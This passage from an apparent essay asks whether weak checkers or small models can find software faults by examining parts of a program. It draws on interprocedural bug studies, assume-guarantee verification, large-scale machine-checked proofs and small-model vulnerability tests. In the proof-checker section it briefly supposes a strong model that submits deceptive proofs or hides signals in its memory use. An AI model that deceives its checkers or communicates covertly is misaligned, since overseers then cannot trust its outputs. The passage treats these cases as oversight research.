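Two functions that run at the same time can interfere through a shared variable even if neither calls the other. In that case, no requirement passes between them along the call graph. The 2011 tool ignored this possibility. *RacerD* (Blackshear, Gorogiannis and colleagues, 2018) describes a later part of Infer that finds data races from summaries. A method's summary can list the memory the method uses and whether a lock protects it, and a program can then compare the summaries of methods that may run at the same time.

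RacerD was designed to produce reports that developers could trust, even though that meant giving up on proving that a program has no data races. In the year to March 2018, Facebook's developers fixed more than 2,500 of the issues it flagged while converting part of the Android app to use several threads. Over that year, the team observed only three data races in the Android code that the tool had missed, all because of errors in the tool itself. Summaries can therefore handle shared state, but someone had to design new ones for it.

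No amount of engineering can remove every gap. In *Undecidability of Context-Sensitive Data-Dependence Analysis*, Reps considered programs that put values into structures and take them out again. If a program stores `a` and `b` as a pair and then takes out the first item, the result depends on `a` but not on `b`. An analysis can track this by matching each "put in" with the right "take out", much as it matches each call with the right return. Reps proved that no method can do both kinds of matching exactly for every program.

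Zhang and Su (2017) explain that practical tools therefore usually model one of the two exactly and approximate the other. *Context-sensitive synchronization-sensitive analysis is undecidable* establishes a similar limit for programs with several threads, where an analysis can't in general account exactly for both calls and the ways threads wait for each other. Landi showed in 1992 that no analysis can always determine whether two names refer to the same memory, and *The undecidability of aliasing* gives simpler proofs of this.

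These theorems also apply to a strong model that reads the whole program, so they give no reason to prefer either approach. They guarantee that any automatic checker for such questions, however the work is divided, will sometimes miss a fault, raise a false alarm or fail to give an answer.

### How many vulnerabilities cross functions

The value of summaries depends partly on how common these faults are. In Li and colleagues' 2024 collection of 769 vulnerabilities, 24.3% were interprocedural. These spanned 2.8 functions on average, counting the one that needed the patch, the one where the failure occurred and any in between. The FFmpeg flaw spans two, which is fewer than average.

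In about three-quarters of the interprocedural cases, the function that needed the patch called the one that failed, either directly or through other functions. In one, a function in a network analysis program passed on the wrong starting position for an address, and the error carried through a second function to a third, which read past the end of the data. In the remaining quarter, the failure came after the patched function had returned. For instance, a Linux function that checks disk layouts failed to reject a bad one, and its caller later wrote outside its memory. A summary can reveal the first kind of fault only if it describes what a function requires, and the second only if it describes what a function guarantees.

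Li and colleagues conclude that their five function-level detectors did worse on interprocedural flaws. At identifying the functions that needed a patch, the detectors averaged an F1 score of about 54 out of 100 on interprocedural flaws and about 60 on others. The F1 score combines the share of faults found with the share of alarms that are correct.

Most of that gap seems to come from the ratio of sound to faulty functions in the tests. The published rates imply that this ratio was about 1.45 in the interprocedural set and about 1.08 in the other. A detector that flagged every function would have scored about 58 and 65, a similar gap, and would have beaten the real detectors. They flagged 78% of the faulty functions and 76% of the sound ones for interprocedural flaws, and about 81% of both for flaws within one function.

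A second task, identifying the function where the failure occurs, provides better evidence of a difference. When the flaw crossed functions, the detectors flagged 75% of the functions that failed and 79% of the others, slightly worse than chance. This isn't surprising, because a function that fails, like `dwt_decode53`, may contain nothing wrong, and the detectors had learned from examples that labelled only the patched function as faulty.

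Existing static analysis tools usually failed to identify the statement that fails. On a set of 72 vulnerabilities of both kinds, Infer identified it in 2.5% of the cases it was tested on, and CodeQL in 8.6%. Checkmarx, a commercial tool, did best at 31.9%, but it flagged an average of 275 statements for each vulnerability when only about one was correct. The test was harsh, because the tools are not designed to pinpoint that statement. Still, the results are a reason for caution about the impressive record at Facebook, where the number of fixes shows that many reports were useful but doesn't measure how many faults the tools missed.

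Li and colleagues wrote their own program to trace each vulnerability from its patch to the failure. A real reviewer would not have the patch, but even with it the program failed to recognise 58.2% of the interprocedural cases. Some of the misses involved variables that were related only in meaning, with no statement in the code linking them.

### Giving language models the callers and callees

A language model might detect such relationships from names, comments and general knowledge. Two studies from 2026 examined whether models find more vulnerabilities when they are also given the functions around the one under review.

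In *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages*, Lira, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) tested four fairly cheap models on 509 vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Python. They gave each model the vulnerable function by itself, then with the code of the functions it calls, and then with the code of the functions that call it. The table shows the percentage of vulnerable functions each model flagged, comparing only functions tested in both ways.

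| Model | Alone → with callees | Alone → with callers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99.2 → 97.9 | 96.8 → 97.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0 → 95.5 | 99.3 → 96.4 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 89.6 → 84.2 | 87.8 → 77.0 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73.8 → 54.0 | 70.6 → 69.2 |

The extra code roughly doubled the length of the prompts for C programs and never clearly helped. Two of the drops in performance were statistically significant, one for GPT-4.1 Mini with callees and one for GPT-5 Mini with callers. GPT-4.1 Mini also did significantly better with callers than with callees.

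But every function in the test was vulnerable, so a model that always answered "vulnerable" would have scored 100%. The test measured how often the models detected flaws, but not how often they flagged sound functions. The extra code could have made them better reviewers overall by reducing these false alarms, and this test would not have shown it. A single assessor checked 986 of the models' explanations and judged that 928 gave the right type of flaw, location and cause. This suggests that the models were not simply flagging everything, although they may have seen some of these published vulnerabilities in training.

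The test also provides little evidence about interaction faults. Lira and colleagues describe the vulnerabilities as interprocedural, but they selected them by looking for callers and callees, which doesn't show that the flaws themselves cross functions. For many of the functions, the researchers could extract no callees or callers. If most of the flaws were visible in one function, the extra code could only have been a distraction.

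Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Function-Level Analysis*, included sound code. They used three sets of C and C++ functions, PrimeVul, TitanVul and CleanVul, in which half the functions were vulnerable and half were not, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Their system, CPRVul, adds summaries to a language model in four steps:

1. An ordinary program finds the function's direct callers, its direct callees and the shared variables it uses.
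2. GPT-4.1 writes a short security profile of each. The profile of a caller, for example, covers where its data comes from, whether it checks that data and what it does with the function's result.
3. GPT-4.1 ranks the profiles by how relevant they are to the function under review, and the system keeps the best ones that fit.
4. A version of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model, reads the function and the profiles, writes out its reasoning and gives a verdict. The researchers had trained it on examples of such reasoning, which GPT-4.1 wrote with the official description of each flaw and its patch in view.

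The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts. UniXcoder is an older, much smaller model that the researchers trained to give a verdict without reasoning.

| Arrangement | PrimeVul | TitanVul | CleanVul |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder, function alone | 56.7 | 63.7 | 58.2 |
| UniXcoder, with the neighbouring code | 54.2 | 62.9 | 55.2 |
| UniXcoder, with profiles | 55.3 | 62.9 | 54.8 |
| Qwen 32B, with profiles but no trained reasoning | 52.5 | 52.4 | 52.4 |
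| Qwen 32B, with trained reasoning but no profiling step | 65.4 | 72.2 | 62.5 |
| Qwen 32B, with both | 67.8 | 73.8 | 64.9 |

Neither the neighbouring code nor the profiles helped UniXcoder, although it can read only 1,024 tokens, which leaves little room for either. The profiles helped the model that had learned to reason about them, but only by 1.6 to 2.4 percentage points. Training it to reason helped far more, by 12.5 to 21.4 points.

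The full system still raised many false alarms. Its published scores imply that it flagged between 62% and 76% of the vulnerable functions and roughly 30% of the sound ones. GPT-4.1 did much worse when it read each PrimeVul function alone without training for the task. It flagged 83% of the vulnerable functions and about 80% of the sound ones.

An average over all kinds of flaw may also understate how much summaries help in finding interaction faults. The full system scored 27 points higher than UniXcoder reading the function alone on PrimeVul flaws in permissions and access control, where the necessary check is often in another function. It scored 7 points lower on TitanVul flaws in which a program releases the same memory twice, an error that depends on the order of events. But each of these categories had fewer than 50 functions, and the comparison mixes the effect of the summaries with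 that of a larger, better-trained model.

### What the writer of a summary has to know

A summary can be entirely true and still hide a fault. Lira and colleagues give an example from libgit2, a library for managing versions of code. One function reads a packet of data and returns zero to signal success. It also returns zero for an empty packet, but sets a pointer to null. The function that calls it checks for an error, finds none and uses the null pointer, which crashes the program.

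"Reads one packet and returns zero on success" would be a fair summary of the first function, but it gives the reader no reason to suspect a fault. The problem would be obvious if the summary included "may return zero with a null pointer". Someone summarising the function can't tell from its code that a caller will forget to check the pointer. A tool like Infer records possible null pointers by design, whether or not anyone is likely to need the information.

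This works for kinds of fault that designers already know about. Li, Zhang and colleagues describe a flaw in the database MariaDB that doesn't fit a standard list so well. A short function reported whether an expression was constant, and "always returns true" would be an accurate and complete summary of it. The flaw lay in how another part of the program, which rearranges queries to make them faster, used that result. It treated some expressions as constant when they were not, and the database crashed. To write a useful summary, someone would have to know what "constant" means in the code that calls the function.

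CPRVul's profiles might have exposed this flaw, because they include what each caller does with the function's result. But GPT-4.1 profiled the callers after the researchers had chosen the function to review, an advantage that isolated workers lack. To review every function this way, it would have to profile the same code again for each neighbour. For the 23,904 functions in the three sets, the researchers extracted about 340,000 callers, callees and shared variables, or about 14 per function.

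The profiles also reach only one call away. Finding a flaw that spans three functions, close to the average in the 2024 collection, may require a fact that is two calls away from the function under review. Static analysis tools handle this by building each function's summary from the summaries of the functions it calls, so that a requirement can be passed up through any number of calls. A language model could do the same, but a fact it omitted from one summary would also be missing from every summary built from it.

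## Which system properties can be proved part by part

Infer can miss faults even of the kinds it is designed to find. People use formal verification when they want a mathematical proof that a system has no fault of a stated kind. One standard method is model checking, in which a program explores every state that a simplified model of the system can reach. The number of states can grow exponentially with the number of parts, so ten parts with ten states each can have ten billion combined states.

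Verification researchers therefore had their own reason to check parts separately, and because they wanted proofs, they had to work out exactly when results about the parts imply a result about the whole. The easiest properties to prove this way are compositional, meaning that they hold for the whole whenever they hold for each part. Many useful properties are not compositional. For example, `dwt_decode53` is safe only if no caller passes it a count of zero, so a proof that it is safe has to assume that no caller does.

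### The basic rule

In assume-guarantee reasoning, someone proves a part correct under a stated assumption about its surroundings, then proves that the surroundings meet the assumption. For a system with two parts, M₁ and M₂, Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues (2008), in *Learning to divide and conquer*, give the simplest rule:

1. ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩: any system that contains M₁ and satisfies assumption A also has property P.
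2. ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩: M₂ guarantees A without assuming anything.
3. Therefore ⟨true⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨P⟩: M₁ and M₂ running together have property P.

The rule works because connecting M₂ to another part can only restrict what M₂ does. The parts perform shared events together, so each can block some of the other's steps but can't add steps that the other's design doesn't allow. So if M₂ satisfies A on its own, it still does when connected to M₁.

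For the FFmpeg flaw, M₁ is `dwt_decode53`, P is the property that it never reads before the start of the table, and A is the assumption that the count is at least one. The first premise holds, but the second fails because `ff_dwt_decode` passes on a count of zero.

Păsăreanu and colleagues use a communication channel with two parts, Input and Output, as an example. Input accepts an item, sends it to Output and waits for an acknowledgement before accepting another. Output delivers the item and then sends the acknowledgement. The property to prove is that the channel alternates between accepting an item and delivering one, starting with accepting.

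Input can't ensure this alone. If Output acknowledged an item without delivering it, Input would accept a second item while the first was still inside. So the proof needs an assumption about Output, roughly that it delivers nothing before receiving something and never acknowledges an item before delivering it. Input has the property under this assumption, and Output satisfies the assumption because it repeats a fixed cycle of receiving, delivering and acknowledging. Each of these claims can be checked without exploring the two parts together.

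### Finding the assumption

An assumption must be strong enough to prove P and weak enough to be true of M₂. Using M₂ itself as the assumption always works, but it saves no work because the first check then covers the whole system. A useful assumption has to leave out most of M₂ and keep only the small part that affects M₁.

Assume-guarantee reasoning is hard to apply to large problems. Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani (1998) found in *You assume, we guarantee* that success depended critically on building suitable abstractions, or simplified stand-ins for the parts. Splitting a design along component boundaries is the obvious approach, but a component often fails to meet its requirements until something puts it in the right context (Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani, 2000, *Decomposing refinement proofs using assume-guarantee reasoning*).

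Păsăreanu and colleagues automated the search with an existing learning algorithm called L\*:

1. The algorithm proposes an assumption.
2. A model checker tests whether M₁ has the property under that assumption. If not, it returns a sequence of events that goes wrong, and the algorithm proposes a new assumption that excludes the sequence.
3. Otherwise, the model checker tests whether M₂ satisfies the assumption. If so, the proof is complete.
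4. If not, the model checker replays M₂'s offending sequence on M₁. If the property fails, the system has a real fault. If the property survives, the assumption was too strict, and the algorithm loosens it.

For the channel, the first proposal let Output acknowledge items but never deliver any. The model checker returned a sequence in which Input accepts an item, sends it, gets an acknowledgement and accepts another. The second proposal led to a proof. The researchers then replaced Output with a version that could receive several items before delivering one. This version violated the second proposal, but the replay found no fault, because Input never sends two items without an acknowledgement in between. The new proof took two more proposals.

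The replay matters for any scheme that combines reports from separate workers, because a part that breaks an assumption may still be harmless in its actual surroundings, so an aggregator that reported every broken assumption would raise false alarms.

The search always ends, and it never makes more proposals than the weakest assumption has states. The weakest assumption is the loosest condition on M₂ that still ensures the property, so the system has the property exactly when M₂ meets that condition. Its size is therefore a fair measure of how much someone checking M₂ has to know about M₁. If it is nearly as complicated as M₁, there isn't much point in checking the parts separately.

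### When each part relies on the other

In the basic rule, only M₁ depends on an assumption. Real components often depend on each other, and circular arguments about them can be valid or invalid. Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport used an example with two numbers, *x* and *y*, that start at zero. One program keeps copying *y* into *x*, and the other keeps copying *x* into *y*. Each number stays at zero as long as the other does, and here it is correct to conclude that both stay at zero forever.

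The same argument fails for the claim that both numbers eventually become 1 and stay there. Each number does so if the other does, but neither ever becomes 1. The argument about zero works because each program could go wrong only after the other had, so neither can go wrong first. The argument about 1 needs something to start the change, and nothing does. Two reviewers who each approve a function on condition that the other function is sound may be relying on the same invalid circular argument.

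Namjoshi and Trefler (2010) showed in *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning Methods* that several existing rules of this sort are incomplete, meaning that some properties hold of a system but can't be proved using only those rules. They then derived a new circular rule that is sound, so it never proves anything false, and complete, so every property of the relevant kind that holds has a proof. The extra statements in such a proof need to describe only the interface between the parts. There is also a straightforward way to convert between circular and non-circular proofs.

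Completeness counts against the strongest form of the sceptics' position because, for this class of properties, every true claim about the whole system can be proved part by part. But it guarantees only that a proof exists. Someone still has to find the statements about the interface, which could be enormous, and John Wentworth expected people to fail at finding them.

### How often splitting saves work

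Once assumptions could be learned automatically, researchers could test how much splitting helps without writing the assumptions by hand each time. In *Breaking up is hard to do*, Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke (2008) took a set of systems that could grow to any size because they contain repeated tasks. For each system and property, they tried every way to divide the system in two. A system with ten components has 511 two-way splits, or 1,022 if it matters which half is M₁. They did this with two verification tools, FLAVERS and LTSA, then followed the splits as they added more copies of the repeated tasks.

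Part-by-part checking could handle a larger system than checking the whole in only a few cases, and in those cases the system was only a few sizes larger. In an earlier account of the study, Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke wrote that this "raises doubts about the usefulness" of assume-guarantee reasoning, though they called the result preliminary.

The study compared which method runs out of time or memory first, since either gives the right answer if it finishes. Both methods used the same tool, so the study tested the effect of splitting itself, like Fukui's comparison of one copy of Claude with five. The results may favor splitting because the study tried every split, while a person with a real system would have to guess a good one. But the study used only two pieces, which put splitting at a disadvantage because at least one piece was still half the system or more.

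Păsăreanu, Cobleigh and colleagues report more encouraging results. They describe a server that lets two clients take turns using a resource. The clients and the server exchange eight kinds of message. When the algorithm considered all eight, it learned an assumption with eight states, but a much smaller one was enough. The researchers therefore changed the method to start with a few kinds of message and add another only when a failed check shows that it is needed. In a case study where a person had picked a smaller set of message kinds by hand, part-by-part checking improved on checking the whole by orders of magnitude.

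These findings are consistent if the gain depends mostly on the interface between the parts. Păsăreanu and colleagues say that such methods do best on well-structured systems whose parts interact in few ways. They reported case studies, whereas Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke examined every split of every system they chose. Someone who splits a program without knowing how its parts interact should probably expect results closer to those of Cobleigh and colleagues.

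### Secrets that leak only when two parts meet

All the properties so far concern one run of a system at a time. For example, a single run is enough to show that items came out of the channel in the wrong order. Some other properties can't be refuted by a single run. Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, gives the example of a phone whose energy-saving mode should never use more power than its normal mode. Refuting this takes two runs with the same actions, one in each mode. Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider named properties of a whole set of runs "hyperproperties" in 2008. Wayne notes that many security properties are of this type.

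Secrecy is the main example. A system keeps a secret if people who see only its public output can't work out anything about its confidential input. One run can't show whether a system keeps a secret, because that depends on whether other runs, with different confidential inputs, would have looked the same from outside.

In the late 1980s, Daryl McCullough showed that two systems can each keep their secrets in this sense but leak them when connected. In a simplified version of his example, two programs, Desk and Archive, send each other confidential messages. Each can send extra messages at any time. Desk also receives confidential orders from staff. Desk counts its orders plus all the messages it sends or receives, and Archive counts all the messages it sends or receives. At some point Desk stops counting and signals Archive to stop too. Each program then publishes whether its total is odd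 or even.

Suppose Desk announces "odd". It may have received one order and handled six messages, or received no orders and handled seven. Since Desk can always send one message more or fewer, its announcement is compatible with any number of orders. Archive's announcement likewise reveals nothing about how many messages Archive received. A worker who examined either program alone could correctly report that it leaks no secrets.

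| Orders | Messages between the programs | Desk announces | Archive announces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | even | even |
| 1 | 6 | odd | even |
| 0 | 7 | odd | odd |
| 1 | 7 | even | odd |

Once the programs are connected, each program receives every message the other sends, so both count the same messages. Their totals can differ only because of the orders. The number of orders staff gave is therefore even if the announcements match and odd if they don't. Anyone who reads both announcements learns this, but would learn nothing from either one alone.

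Connecting parts only removes possible behaviour, which is why the basic rule is valid and also why the leak occurs. If no run of a part delivers items in the wrong order, removing some of its runs can't introduce one that does. Secrecy, however, requires certain other runs to be possible. Desk's secret was safe because an extra message could always have made up for an extra order. After the connection, the extra message also changes Archive's total, so the alternative run that protected the secret is no longer possible.

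Two methods partly solve this problem. McCullough proposed a stricter condition, called restrictiveness, which holds for a combined system whenever it holds for each part. Since Desk and Archive leak when combined, at least one of them must fail this condition. Workers could check it one part at a time, but they would also reject some parts that are safe where they are used. The other method, self-composition, works for hyperproperties that two runs can refute. A verifier models two copies of the system side by side, gives them the same public input and different secrets, and checks that their public outputs agree. This turns a claim about two runs into a claim about one run of a doubled system, but a model with 1,000 states can grow to as many as a million.

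Much also depends on what the workers report. Workers can truthfully report that Desk and Archive each "keep their secrets", but those two reports give an aggregator no sign of a leak. A report that a system "announces whether the number of confidential events was odd or even" might be enough for a capable aggregator to find it. As with function summaries, the worker has to record a fact that looks harmless when its part is examined alone.

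### Machine-checked proofs for 123 libraries

Until recently, the usual objection to proving properties of whole programs was the effort required. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes formal verification as work that has historically taken experts years. In a project with Theorem, a formal verification company, Anthropic had its model Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

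The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for fuzz testing, which runs a program on huge numbers of random or malformed inputs to see whether it crashes. Each test is a small program that feeds an input to some part of a library. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved that 239 of these test programs exit normally on every input under 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion (a check the programmer wrote into the code). There are far more such inputs than anyone could test one by one.

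These claims cover a whole compiled program, from reading the input to exiting, so the number of functions a fault spans doesn't matter. Such a theorem about a test of the old FFmpeg decoder would have been false, and trying to prove it should have exposed the zero count. Something similar happened with other libraries. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including a buffer overflow (writing past the end of a block of memory) in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

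*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (Smith, 2026) reports about 180 million lines of proof. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program with 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. The project took a few weeks.

The proofs apply only to programs compiled for RISC-V, a processor design much less common than the x86 chips in most PCs and servers. They assume a model of how Linux behaves, a fixed amount of memory and a single thread, so they don't cover interference between threads. Claude couldn't prove some targets, and Anthropic is publishing specifications for unproved ones. EconoTimes adds that the libraries may still have other bugs.

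The team automatically converted existing fuzz tests into formal statements. This let it cover so many libraries, because nobody had to write out what each one is supposed to do. The people who wrote the tests had, in effect, chosen which functions the proofs would cover and how to call them. Anthropic and Theorem chose what counts as a failure, the size limit and the model of the computer.

It also means that every theorem rests on the assumption that the library is used the way the test uses it. An application might call the same functions in another order, or with values that the test never passes, so someone would have to show that the application stays within what the proof covers. This is again the second premise of the assume-guarantee rule.

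Other teams have gone further in some of these respects. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes an end-to-end proof about a Linux program for x86 processors. The project combines leading models with guidance from human experts. In November, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (*AlphaProof Code*, 2026) proved security properties of the unmodified machine code of `libsignal`, the main implementation of the encryption protocol behind the Signal messaging app. Their theorems cover authentication and the secrecy of the handshake that sets up a conversation, so whole-program proofs are no longer limited to showing that software doesn't crash.

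### What a proof checker adds

No person could read 180 million lines of proof, and nobody has to trust Claude to have written them correctly. A program called Rocq checked them. Rocq is a proof assistant, and the part of it that decides whether a proof is valid, its kernel, is small. The kernel knows a fixed set of logical rules and accepts a step only if one of them permits it. For the patched FFmpeg code, one fragment of a proof might go like this:

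1. At this point in the program, the count is at least one.
2. If a number is at least one, then that number minus one is at least zero.
3. Therefore the count minus one is at least zero.

The kernel can confirm that the third line follows from the first two without any information about what a picture or a table is. It also requires a proof of the first line, and none exists for the unpatched program because the line is false there.

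A proof checker is a weak overseer that verifies a strong system's argument about a whole program one small step at a time. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argues that it doesn't matter if a language model invents nonsense while writing a proof, because the checker will reject the result and make the model try again. The checker will also reject false proofs from a model that is trying to deceive. Because it examines every step, it catches a false step even in a long proof, whereas in the physics debates neither side could locate the error.

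A weak language model could not do the kernel's job. If it judged each of 180 million lines separately with 99.999% accuracy, it would still make about 1,800 mistakes. The division of work is also the reverse of what the optimists have in mind, because the strong model does the hard part. It splits the argument into steps and finds the intermediate claims that connect distant pieces of code, and the checker only confirms them. The success of these projects is therefore good evidence that simple checks of parts can establish a claim about the whole if something capable has done the splitting, but not that weak models could find the faults themselves.

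The checker also can't check whether the theorem is the one people needed. A decoder that ignores every picture and exits at once would never crash, so it would satisfy a theorem of the kind Claude proved. The program in Eliezer Yudkowsky's example, which solves a Rubik's cube while sending signals through its pattern of memory use, could come with a flawless proof that it solves the cube. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), written by two employees of a company that verifies software, says that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to writing the specification and choosing the right model and assumptions. Wayne says that no formal method helps with a property that nobody knows how to write as a formula.

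Faults can also arise where the verified part interacts with something outside the proof. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzz testing a verified version of zlib, a data compression library. The proof was written in Lean, a proof assistant similar to Rocq. The testing found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that the verified program needs to run. The Ethereum Foundation, which runs a verification project for cryptographic software, lists other things that its proofs assume to be correct, including the tools that translate code into the proof assistant's language and whatever happens to the code afterwards.

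In mathematics it is easier to be sure that the statement being proved is the intended one. When Anthropic used a team of Claude agents to produce a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 2026, a separate program confirmed that the theorem they proved matched the version in Lean's standard library of mathematics. Most software has no agreed statement to compare the specification with, so somebody has to read the specification and judge whether it is right.

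Chaudhuri and colleagues generated about 6.5 million lines of proof for `libsignal`, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and definitions that a reader has to trust. A person guided the AI agent that wrote the specifications. The specifications and definitions are far shorter than the proof, but they are still as long as a substantial program, and two definitions could each look reasonable and together fail to rule out an attack. Weak models that review a specification piece by piece could miss such a gap for the same reasons they could miss one in code.

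## Small models against a strong model on real vulnerabilities

In 2026 a public dispute led several groups to compare small models with a strong one at finding real flaws in widely used software. The dispute began on 7 April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding and exploiting such flaws for a general release. Anthropic gave selected organisations access first so they could repair their software. Its examples included a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD and a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, both operating systems, and a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg.

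AISLE and Semgrep, which ran the best-known tests in reply, both sell security products. AISLE sells a system built around ordinary models, so it gains if buyers believe the system matters more than the model. Semgrep sells code-analysis tools that it combines with models.

Anthropic had Claude rank a project's files by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs, then started many copies of Mythos on different files. So both sides of the dispute split the work by file, at least at first. But a copy of Mythos could run the software to test a suspicion, which most of the small models in these experiments could not do.

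### One function with hints

Within two days, AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, published the company's first reply, *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. He gave each function that contained one of the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws Anthropic had reported to eight cheap or openly available models. Each model got a single request and no tools. The smallest used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time.

The FreeBSD function rebuilds the header of a network message in a block of 128 bytes. Fixed fields take up the first 32. The function then copies in the sender's credentials without checking that they fit in the remaining 96. Credentials longer than that overwrite neighbouring memory, and all eight models found this flaw.

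The missing check belongs right next to the copy, so that one function contains nearly everything needed to find the flaw. Finding it is therefore weak evidence that a model can find interaction faults. The function doesn't show whether its callers have already limited the length, but AISLE's prompt supplied part of that information by stating that the length comes from the network packet.

The OpenBSD flaw is also in one function but takes more reasoning to understand. The function keeps a list of gaps in the data that another computer has received. It fails to reject a range that starts too early, and its comparisons give wrong results for numbers about two billion apart. Together these errors can empty the list just before the code tries to add to it. One of the eight models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120b, worked out the full sequence. Kimi K2 got part of it, and Qwen3 32B called the code robust.

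Fort acknowledges that the prompts often contained hints, such as an instruction to consider wraparound, which is the fault in those comparisons. He calls the results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan.

A reader then noticed that one of the models also reported a vulnerability in the repaired FreeBSD function. Fort ran six models three times each on both versions. The models flagged the faulty version in all 18 runs and the repaired version in 12 of 18. GPT-OSS-120b was right every time. Three of the others flagged both versions in every run, so despite their perfect detection rate on this function, a reviewer could not use their reports to tell the two versions apart.

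The most common mistake was to argue that the length could be negative and so get past the new check. FreeBSD declares the length as an unsigned number, so it can't be negative, but the declaration is in a different file from the function. Splitting a program can therefore cause false alarms as well as missed faults, although here the models could have avoided the mistake by applying the rules of C, even without seeing the declaration.

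The models' rankings also changed from task to task. GPT-OSS-120b, which did best on OpenBSD, failed a short Java exercise in which the program puts a user's text in a list but never uses the text, while the much smaller GPT-OSS-20b passed. Scores on one kind of flaw are therefore a poor guide to choosing a weak model for another.

Sceptics of Anthropic's claims widely cited AISLE's results, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a review by a penetration tester (someone organisations pay to break into their systems). But AISLE had tested only whether a model can recognise a flaw once somebody has found the right few dozen lines of code.

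### The whole file or the function alone

In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), Semgrep tested how much that selection had helped the models. It asked five models to find the vulnerability, first in the whole file and then in the single function that contained it. Each model had eight tries with the file and eight with the function. The table shows how many of each eight produced a main finding that was at least partly right.

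| Model | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, function | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 | 8 | 0 | unclear |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 1 | 8 | 0 | 7 |

No model gave a complete finding from a whole file. Opus 4.6 mentioned the faulty FreeBSD function in seven of its eight runs, but only after reporting some other bug. Semgrep's text and tables are inconsistent about DeepSeek on the FreeBSD function.

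The same models improved sharply when they had less to read. Fukui found the reverse, with five isolated copies of Claude missing most of the contradictions that one copy had found. In Xu and colleagues' fidelity model, splitting loses almost no task fidelity when one piece contains the whole flaw, and the shorter input is almost entirely beneficial.

But Semgrep knew which function to show. Someone checking an unfamiliar file would have to submit every function in it, and asking the model to find "the vulnerability" encourages it to report one each time. Semgrep included no code without vulnerabilities, so it didn't measure how many false alarms this would produce.

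The details also suggest how much AISLE's hints may have helped. A complete account of the OpenBSD flaw has three parts. Given the function, the models usually found two of them, but they identified the third, the faulty comparisons, in only 4 of 40 runs. In one of those four, DeepSeek still concluded that the code was safe. AISLE's hint about wraparound pointed to this third part.

No run earned full marks on FreeBSD either, even when the model was given only the function. To earn full marks, a run had to state the 400-byte limit that FreeBSD sets on credentials elsewhere, or the size of the overflow that follows from it. AISLE counted a model as successful if it found the overflow, so part of the gap between the two companies' results comes from how they marked the answers.

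### A scanner that reads one file at a time

Fort's answer to the charge of hand-picking was that a well-designed system narrows the search by itself. On 14 April, three days before Semgrep published, Fort, in *System Over Model*, had already described a deliberately crude system of this kind. It handles every file separately, in three stages:

1. **Briefing.** A model reads the file and notes what it does, where untrusted data enters, which blocks of memory have a fixed size and which pointers could be null. It can request a text search of the whole repository, and the results go to the next stage.
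2. **Scan.** A second request gives the model the file and the briefing, with worked examples of common memory errors, and asks for bugs.
3. **Triage.** The model reviews each finding in several sceptical rounds, again with text search. A final request, the arbiter, decides whether to keep it.

The default model at every stage was gpt-5.4-nano, the smallest in OpenAI's range. It couldn't format its answers reliably, so much of the scanner's code interprets them.

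The briefings resemble the summaries that static analysis tools write, but the scanner never passes a file's briefing to the readers of other files, so a fact can get from one file to another only through text search. For the FFmpeg flaw, a search for `ndeclevels` would list the lines that set or use the count, and further searches might lead back to the code that subtracts one. A tool like Infer doesn't need a suspicion to start from, but the model has to suspect the count before it searches for it.

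Fort first tried the scanner on the known FreeBSD flaw, giving it the whole 1,653-line file. Three of the models were also used in the earlier test, so the two sets of results can be roughly compared.

| Three models, three runs each | Flagged the faulty code | Flagged the repaired code |
|---|---|---|
| One request, function alone | 9 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Scanner, whole file | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |

The scanner missed the flaw more often, perhaps because of the longer input, the triage or both, but it also raised fewer false alarms. The last column counts only false alarms about this flaw, not anything else the scanner wrongly reported in the same file.

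Fort then ran the scanner on the whole FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel has about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines, and the run took ten hours. All of AISLE's work that weekend, including a scan of the OpenBSD kernel and the tests on known flaws, cost less than $100 in model fees.

Hundreds of findings survived triage. Fort sorted them by the scanner's confidence score and used coding assistants to examine the top 30 to 40 more closely. Several were real bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one and credited AISLE with the fix, and FreeBSD's security team began investigating another, a memory error about 26 years old.

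Without being told where to look, a very small model, gpt-5.4-nano, helped find bugs that people and other tools had missed for years. It reduced 35,000 files to a list short enough for a strong reviewer to check. Fort calls that review essential, and the coding assistants used in it presumably ran on much more capable models. Someone who can't trust the strong reviewer would still need another way to make the hardest decisions.

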